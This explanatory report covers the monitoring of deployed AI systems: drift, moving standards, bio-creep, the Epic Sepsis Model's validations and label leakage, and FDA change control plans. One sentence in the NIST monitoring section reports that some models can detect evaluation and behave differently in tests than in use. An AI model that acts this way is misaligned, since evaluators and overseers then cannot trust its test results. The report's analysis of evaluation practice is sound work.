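# Continuous re-assessment of deployed AI systems against changing standards

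## One-time acceptance tests and the alternative

Continuous re-assessment of an AI system means repeatedly measuring it while it is in use and revising the standard it must meet as circumstances change. Most AI systems instead go through a simpler check called an acceptance test. A developer, customer or regulator runs this test once, before use, to decide whether the system may be deployed. The pass mark is often a fixed threshold, such as 95% accuracy, which the tester sets in advance and does not change.

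Re-assessment has two parts, and an organisation can adopt one without the other. Continuous validation means repeatedly measuring a system in use to check that it still does the job its users accepted it for. A moving standard is a requirement that the responsible body revises over time, for instance to match the best products on the market or the current performance of human professionals. For example, a hospital that checks the same software against the same figure every month has continuous validation but no moving standard.

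### How an acceptance test works

The tester collects a sample of cases and establishes the correct answer, or ground truth, for each one. The tester then uses a metric to score the system's answers against the ground truth, and accepts the system only if the score reaches the threshold.

ContaCT is a typical example. The software examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible blockage in a large vessel. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes how the manufacturer compared the software's output with neuroradiologists' analysis of the same images. The software achieved 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2018.

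Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without the condition that it flags, which for ContaCT was 11%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged, which for ContaCT was 89%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, so when the condition is rare, accuracy depends mostly on specificity. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 scans show a blockage. The table applies ContaCT's rates to these scans and compares the results with those of a program that never flags a scan.

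| Program | Blockages flagged | Blockages missed | False alarms | Healthy scans cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT's rates | 87 | 13 | 209 | 1,691 | 88.9% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 | 95.0% |

A buyer who insisted on 95% accuracy would accept the program that finds nothing and reject ContaCT. This is one reason testers of medical software usually report sensitivity and specificity, which, as Feng and colleagues note, tend not to depend on how common the disease is. The burden on staff does depend on how common it is, and in this example only 87 of the 296 alarms (29%) would be real.

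Many systems produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the cut-off above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. Scores that carry no information give 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate the two groups give 1. Because the AUROC averages over all cut-offs, including many that nobody would use, a high value does not guarantee good results at the cut-off a hospital has set.

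All of these figures are also estimates. A system that gets 380 of 400 test cases right has an observed accuracy of 95%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. That margin applies only to cases that resemble the sample.

### What can change after acceptance

The resemblance can end for several reasons. The system changes when its developer retrains it or adds a feature, or when it keeps learning during use. The world also changes, which can cause drift, a change over time in the system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers, that can alter its accuracy. Finally, the standard can change because better alternatives appear, legislators pass a new law or the public expects more.

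Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether an item will be in stock at a particular store. The model suffered drift in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic began and customers stripped shops of toilet paper and hand sanitiser. The metric that the company used to evaluate it fell from 93% to 61%. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 26 experts in AI assessment, suggests that the company noticed the drop too late and describes the model as one that suggested replacements for missing products. The original report, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), differs on both points. It says that the model predicted availability and that the falling metric alerted the engineers. They cut the training data from several weeks' worth to ten days' at most and ran the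 predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the figure was back to about 85%. Instacart's own account adds that supply disruptions and labour shortages kept stocks fluctuating, which made availability harder to predict.

Instacart had the advantage of getting its ground truth almost at once, because the people who collected the orders marked each item as found or not found. Zillow, an online property company, had to wait months. It bought homes at prices that relied on an algorithm's estimates and tried to resell them at a profit. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) follows one house near Cincinnati that Zillow bought in the summer of 2021 for $350,000, listed for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter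 for more than it now expected to sell them for. It closed the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Brecker and colleagues attribute the loss to model drift that Zillow detected late, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The algorithm was already struggling with an overheated market by the spring of 2021, as Lambert reports, while the company was buying faster than ever. The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021) quotes the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, telling analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace".

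Crash tests offer a clear case of a standard changing while the product stayed the same. In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adult occupants from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In 2017 the same model, still on sale, became the first car to receive zero stars. According to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017), every car tested in recent history outclassed it. The criteria had also changed, according to Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating*. The lower rating therefore reflects more demanding requirements and better rival cars, not a decline in the Punto.

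### Four designs

Someone who proposes to "keep testing" a system may have any of several arrangements in mind, and they answer different questions.

A one-time test shows how a system performed on one sample on one date. It is cheap, and it may be enough for a product that rarely changes and operates in a stable environment. Certifiers often treat the result as valid for a set period. Certificates under the EU's data protection regulation, for example, last three years with yearly checks, provided that the product does not change substantially. Brecker and colleagues advise against applying that rule to AI, because drift can ruin a system's predictions even when the system itself has not changed. They note that a model that perfectly predicted a bakery's demand for rolls three years ago is most likely wrong today.

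Retesting against the same fixed threshold shows whether a system still reaches the level its users once thought sufficient. It catches drift and harmful updates, and it produces a series of results that anyone can compare. It cannot show whether that level is still sufficient. A Punto that met the 2005 criteria, for example, would presumably have kept meeting them. A system that has improved can also lose all its gains and still pass. Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose versions got better for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. When the approval rule compared each new version only with the first one, performance rose and fell almost as if the regulator had approved every version.

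A system can be retested against a comparator that changes over time, such as its previous version, a rival product or human professionals, instead of a fixed figure. This shows whether the system is keeping up with current alternatives, but not whether it or the comparator is good enough. When the comparator is the system's own latest version, quality can decline gradually even though every update passes. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Feng and colleagues tested a rule that accepts an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves. They then simulated updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. The rule accepts every update, yet each pair lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points.

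In the same study, requiring each new version to perform acceptably against every previously approved version kept bio-creep under control. However, the simpler rule of comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance of all the policies in the simulation with alternating improvement and decline. These findings come mainly from simulations with an unchanging patient population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier safeguards against bio-creep control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same, which it does not under drift.

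Revising the test itself means changing the tasks, the correct answers or the scoring. The new test can measure what matters now, but its results alone no longer show whether anything has improved. Education researchers know this problem from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of American pupils. In 1986 its reading scores appeared to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds while rising slightly among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) tried to explain this pattern in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*. Changes in the test's design were a suspected cause, and Education Week (1988) reported that officials planned studies to validate how the test was run. Albert Beaton later summarized the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

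Following that rule strictly has a drawback. Andrew Ho, a Harvard specialist in educational measurement, notes that a test that never changes becomes a weaker measure of what students are currently learning. *Setting New Standards* (National Academies, 2017) explains that NAEP addresses this by running two programmes side by side, one that keeps up with the curriculum and one that stays the same. When the updated test changes, its managers can continue the old trend line, start a new one, or report both for a few rounds before retiring the old one. In 2005 they judged the changes to the mathematics test minor for grades 4 and 8 and kept the trend going back to 1990, but for grade 12 they broke the trend and set new achievement levels. Builders of refreshed benchmarks for language models face the same choice.

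### The case for fixed thresholds

A developer who knows the required figure before starting work can budget for it and tell when the product is finished. A customer can write the figure into a contract, and a court can decide whether the supplier met it. A moving standard removes much of this certainty, and it can favour incumbents. Feng and colleagues observe that manufacturers have used product changes to hold off competition, since rivals struggle to compare themselves with "an ever-changing benchmark".

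Fixed criteria also settle in advance what counts as failure. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, shows what happens without them. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met another definition of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) conclude in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors who lack a clear specification can reach opposite verdicts on the same data. Fixing the definition beforehand would have stopped either side from choosing one after seeing the results, though not everyone would have agreed with it.

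The most important argument against letting an organisation revise its own standard is that, after its system fails, it will be tempted to decide that the requirement was too strict. Instacart's 85% in June 2020 was respectable for a chaotic period but eight points below what the company had achieved in normal times, so a manager free to choose the comparison could have called it a success or a failure. At Zillow, a limit on the gap between estimated and actual sale prices might have stopped the buying earlier if it had been set before the boom and had bound management.

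Critics reply that suppliers can game a fixed test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which the company engineered its cars to pass emissions tests. The objection is sound, but a supplier can also game a moving standard by influencing the choice of comparator so that a weak one is picked.

### The case for re-assessment

None of these advantages helps if the system no longer behaves as it did in the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from this problem. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", and the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial operation. This definition of monitoring is broader than continuous validation because it also includes collecting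 incident reports and studying how people use a system.

NIST gives monitoring three purposes:

- to validate that a system works reliably and as expected in real conditions
- to track unforeseen outputs, which may arise because inputs change or because the same input can produce different outputs
- to identify unexpected consequences of putting a system into a new or changing context

Acceptance tests serve all three poorly because testers mostly run them in controlled environments. Rao and colleagues add the newer problem that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in a test than in use.

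One-time tests also miss cases too rare to appear in any reasonable test sample. A data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a healthcare system that analysed people's steps to detect certain illnesses. It performed well in testing, but in use it could not recognise how one person's rare illness had altered their gait, and the developers at first blamed the sensor.

The evidence that re-assessment is needed is stronger than the evidence for how to do it. NIST's report is based on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, so it documents what practitioners think but does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents. Participants named many obstacles and disagreed, or had no view, on basic matters such as how often to measure ("Does continuous really mean continuous?" one asked) and what should trigger a new evaluation.

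### Oversight and control

Continuous validation is a form of oversight, which people often confuse with control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define control as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to management and policy or takes place after the event, and it often works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. The limits engineers program into a car's fuel injection are control, which is necessary because the process runs too fast for a person to supervise. Near-miss reports and appeals against automated decisions are oversight.

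Control requires designers to specify in advance what the system may do, or a person to judge it in real time. Neither is feasible when the context keeps changing or the system acts too quickly. Oversight requires people to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. In Manheim and Homewood's view, adding a human who merely approves the machine's decisions provides only the appearance of oversight.

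Oversight meant to prevent harm also depends on control, because someone must be able to act on a warning. At Instacart, the engineers who saw the metric fall had the authority to retrain the model. Zillow's managers had the authority to slow down their purchases but chose to speed them up.

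## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse than its reported accuracy

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Patients who receive antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records and warns staff when the risk of sepsis looks high.

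The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most common sepsis alarms in the United States. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had adequately tested it on their patients.

### How a score becomes an alert

The original version is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each item in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score, here from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. Epic developed the model using pooled records from three healthcare organisations. The records covered 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

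The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay and sends an alert when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a cut-off between five and eight, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose six. The model's inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis.

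### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the sepsis model's scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A case counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.

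Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

At the cut-off of six, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%), even though 18% of all patients (6,971) scored high enough for an alert. By these figures, about one alert in eight was correct. Many of the correct alerts would also have been unnecessary, because only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

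Epic's test and the Michigan test defined sepsis differently and used different patients, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures does not mean that Epic miscalculated. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently and which are a poor guide to when sepsis began.

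The model also did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a later comparison summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests of the original version.

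The Michigan result is not evidence of drift, because nothing suggests the model ever did better there. The missing step was local validation, in which a hospital tests a product on its own patients. Michigan could have run the model for several months without showing staff the scores, and would probably have discovered the problem before launch.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Drift became a concern in the spring of 2020. The University of Michigan paused the alerts that April because nurses said there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting alerts at hospitals in four health systems, using a cut-off of six and at most one alert per patient per day.

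The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, between the week that began three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the week that began three weeks after it. But daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. The total number of alerts also rose, which the cancellations cannot explain and which was probably due to the arrival of seriously ill COVID-19 patients.

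Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures show that the model's inputs and workload changed, but not necessarily that its performance declined. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC could have missed the problem its nurses were reporting. Alert counts are available immediately, without confirming which patients had sepsis, but they cannot show whether the additional alerts were right. Even correct alerts may not have helped much, because hospitals had designed many of their responses for bacterial sepsis.

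### Scores that reflect treatment already under way

Instacart learned almost immediately whether its predictions were right, while Zillow had to wait months. Hospitals have a harder problem because doctors' actions affect both the score and the outcome.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, the software sends an alert at 12:20, and at 1 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluator who counts every alert before 1 p.m. will record a success with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

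Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from such cases. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test that helps to assess sepsis) as signs that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time counting fewer of its scores.

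| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the definition and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same software appears excellent, mediocre or useless on the same patients, depending on when the evaluator stops counting. The last row is closest to what a hospital wants to know, because an alarm is most valuable before anyone has noticed the illness.

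However, 0.47 probably overstates how much the model depended on doctors' actions. Less information is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, so leakage seems to explain some but not all of the drop. The result also depends on what counts as recognition. Some clinicians may order a lactate test as a precaution, and when the researchers counted only orders for antibiotics and fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still weak.

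### Alarms that change the outcome

A second difficulty arises when an alarm works. Staff treat the patients it flags, which prevents the illness in some of them. The hospital's records then show these prevented cases as false alarms.

Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes early. An alarm flags 60 of these 100, along with 140 of the other 900. If the hospital hides the alerts from staff, the records will show a sensitivity of 60%, and 60 of the 200 alerts (30%) will be right. Now suppose staff see the alerts and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 60 flagged cases. The records will show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the alarm flagged 30. Its sensitivity appears to have dropped to 43%, although the alarm has not changed and 30 people have avoided sepsis.

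The table adds a more effective treatment that prevents 90% of the flagged cases. The AUROC is calculated for a yes-or-no alarm, so it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Situation | Recorded sepsis cases | Cases flagged | Sensitivity | Alerts that appear right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm runs silently | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Treatment prevents half of flagged cases | 70 | 30 | 43% | 15% | 0.62 |
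| Treatment prevents 90% of flagged cases | 46 | 6 | 13% | 3% | 0.46 |

As treatment becomes more effective, the alarm appears less accurate, until it seems to do worse than guessing. A hospital that required a fixed minimum sensitivity of 50% would switch off the alarm just when it was helping patients most. Retraining the model on the resulting patient records could make its predictions worse, because patients it had helped to save would be labeled as never having been at risk.

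The bias can also make an alarm look better than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so help a patient without sepsis meet the criteria. If this happened to 20 of the 140 patients whom the alarm had wrongly flagged, and treatment prevented no cases, the records would show 120 cases, 80 of them flagged. The alarm's sensitivity would appear to be 67% instead of 60%.

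Either bias matters more when staff act on the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the original Epic model did not speed up antibiotics for patients with sepsis. If an alarm doesn't change care, it can't distort outcomes much. Other alarms may have a larger effect. In the meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which covers many kinds of alert, the risk of death across 18 studies was about 19% lower with an alert system than without one.

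The simplest solution is to measure accuracy while nobody sees the alerts. Wong, Otles and colleagues came close to this in 2021 by leaving out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. Hiding alerts is easy before launch but harder once clinicians rely on them. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random selection of patients, which would also show whether the alarm improves patients' health, but it would have to justify withholding a warning that might save a life.

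### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can adjust the new version to their own historical data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic's tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so the developer's figures held up well this time. The original version, which was still running silently, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the updated model at every site.

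The new model also passed a version of the test that its predecessor had failed, in which the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that recognition, depending on the site.

False alarms remain common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. That cut-off ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

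The headline figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis during that period. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The comparison between versions has a further weakness, because staff saw only the new model's alerts. If those alerts led to more cultures and antibiotics, they could have made the new version look better than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give two reasons to think it was small. All four sites had already been using the original model's alerts, so the change in practice was limited, and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch. In the example above, comparing sepsis rates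 would probably detect a fall from 100 cases to 70 but could miss a smaller one. The improvement was large and consistent enough that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

Even an alert that correctly predicts a patient will meet the formal definition of sepsis may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At three of the four sites in the 2026 study, the typical correct alert came less than seven and a half hours before the criteria were met, and at Emory it came less than two hours before.

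### How many hospitals check

The best recent figures come from an American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records in 2024. Of these, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models.

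These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and they assessed themselves. The survey shows how many hospitals did some evaluation but not how rigorous it was. 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models, although the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology.

Results also depend on how researchers count. A Health Affairs study based on the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them, MedTech Dive reported. Chang and colleagues give 80% for accuracy checks in the same year, but this includes 17% that checked only some or a few of their models. Excluding those hospitals leaves 63%, which is close to the other study's 61%.

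*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), published in November, makes a much bleaker claim. It describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians after launch. The article does not name the review, its authors or the journal, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. The title also goes further than the finding, because a hospital may have had oversight that the study did not mention. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be consistent with its presence in about a fifth of projects.

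Hospitals that monitor their models still need someone with the authority to act on the results. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Sharing the work may bring in more expertise, but it can also leave each group assuming that another is doing it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one of several examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Michigan's decision to pause its alerts in 2020 shows that a hospital can act within weeks when staff complain and someone has the power to respond.

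Replacing a weak model can take much longer. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version for live predictions by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, three years after Epic released the second version.

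## Medical device approvals that allow for change

A hospital without the staff to test software on its own patients relies on checks others have made. For medical devices in the United States, the main check is the FDA's review before a product goes on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA assesses a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely unchanged during use. Some clinical software never goes through this review because Congress has excluded certain programs that help health professionals make decisions.

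That expectation suits a scalpel, because its maker chooses the steel and shape before the review, and new blades of the same design cut in much the same way in every hospital. But the maker of software that reads X-rays may retrain it on new images, and the retrained version can do better overall while doing worse for some patients. Tests of the old version are then weak evidence about the new one. Even an unchanged version may perform differently from one hospital to the next, because scanners and patients differ.

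More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If it later makes a significant change, it generally has to file again. Devices in the highest risk class need premarket approval, which is stricter, and changes to them generally need a supplement to that approval. A manufacturer that must pay for a new application each time it retrains a model has a reason not to retrain an ageing one.

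The number of FDA-authorised AI devices is growing quickly. The hospital association counted more than 1,240 in December 2025, and the Congressional Research Service reported about 1,450 in June 2026.

### How a change control plan works

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes when it gets permission to sell the device. The FDA proposed the idea for AI software in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. If a later change is consistent with the authorised plan and the device remains safe and effective, the manufacturer does not need to file a new submission.

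The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts:

- **Planned modifications:** the manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new make of scanner.
- **Protocol:** the manufacturer sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the test data and the pass marks.
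- **Impact assessment:** the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach. But the authorised plan limits what the manufacturer can change without returning to the FDA.

A significant change that the plan does not cover still needs a new submission. If a company has permission to retrain a tool that finds collapsed lungs in adults, it cannot use that permission to market the tool for children or for broken ribs. It also cannot pass a disappointing version by lowering the plan's pass marks, because a significant change to the plan must go back to the FDA too. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the agency provides a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers decide which changes qualify.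 The EU's AI Act has a similar rule on planned changes.

### One tool, retrained twice

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The company sets aside 1,000 test images from hospitals that supply none of its training data. Of these, 400 show a collapsed lung and 600 do not.

The company may release a retrained version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. This is stricter than requiring an observed score of 85%, because it allows for luck in the choice of test images. The table gives invented results for three versions, with the lower end of each interval in brackets.

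| Version | Collapsed lungs flagged | Sensitivity | Other images cleared | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 of 400 | 90.0% (86.7%) | 534 of 600 | 89.0% (86.2%) | Already authorised |
| Retrained A | 368 of 400 | 92.0% (88.9%) | 528 of 600 | 88.0% (85.2%) | Company may release it |
| Retrained B | 380 of 400 | 95.0% (92.4%) | 516 of 600 | 86.0% (83.0%) | Company may not release it |

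Version B flags 12 more collapsed lungs than version A but also raises 12 more false alarms. Many doctors would accept that exchange, but the company cannot release B under its plan. It could raise the cut-off and test again, if the protocol allows this, or ask the FDA to authorise B separately. The plan prevents the company from deciding, after seeing the results, that specificity matters less.

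In this example the system changes while the criteria stay fixed. A change control plan therefore makes it easier to update a product but does not update the standard. If rival products reached 97% on both measures, the company could still release a version that scored 90%. A new version could also lose most of an earlier improvement and still pass, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. A plan could instead require each version to match the best one so far, but the company would have to agree to this stricter target before knowing whether it could meet it.

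The protocol also needs to limit repeated attempts. A version whose true specificity is exactly 85% has about a 2% chance of passing the specificity test by luck. If the company tested 20 such versions, each on a fresh set of images, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would pass. Reusing the same 1,000 images causes a different problem, because the developers gradually learn which adjustments suit those images.

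Change control plans are harder to write for generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. A company can count the collapsed lungs its device misses, but it is less clear how to count the errors in a chatbot's conversation with a patient. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device as of June 2026. *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the agency published a discussion paper in August asking how it should regulate such devices.

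### The FDA's questions about drift

The tests in the example take place when the company wants to release a new version. If a hospital buys different scanners while the software stays the same, those tests will not reveal any resulting drop in accuracy.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, methods that "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which indicators organisations use to measure performance, where their data come from, and how they combine expert review with automated checks. It also asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how users' habits affect a device over time. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings.

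The request proposed no rules, and the FDA said it was not announcing draft policy. The questions were also basic for an agency that had authorised more than a thousand of these products.

Recall records give some idea of how often AI devices fail after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study in JAMA Health Forum of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had a total of 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

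Faults that existed from the start probably caused more of these early recalls than drift did, so the recalls are at least as much a reason for better testing before sale as for monitoring afterwards. However, the share of early recalls is exaggerated because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one. Recalls also cover only the faults that someone noticed, and a gradual loss of accuracy is easy to miss.

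### What industry, hospitals and patients answered

The FDA received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported. Manufacturers mostly argued that the law already requires what the agency wants. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several of their comments at length. AdvaMed, a large trade association, wrote that the right answer was "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" but to use the quality management systems that companies already run. It warned that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm patient safety and innovation.

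The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) noted that the FDA's quality regulation already requires every device maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control products that do not meet their specifications, and make improvements, including through post-market surveillance. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's focus on drift and real-world performance "timely and essential". It too wanted the agency to rely on existing systems, and said that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

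The companies' concern about duplication is reasonable, because two overlapping sets of rules would cost money without necessarily catching more errors, and the FDA can already act against a manufacturer that ignores complaints. But a complaint depends on someone noticing a fault. Nurses at Michigan complained when the Epic Sepsis Model produced too many alerts, whereas staff have nothing to complain about when an alarm fails to flag a patient. To find missed cases, someone has to compare the software's output with the correct answers, and a company can run a complaints system without doing so.

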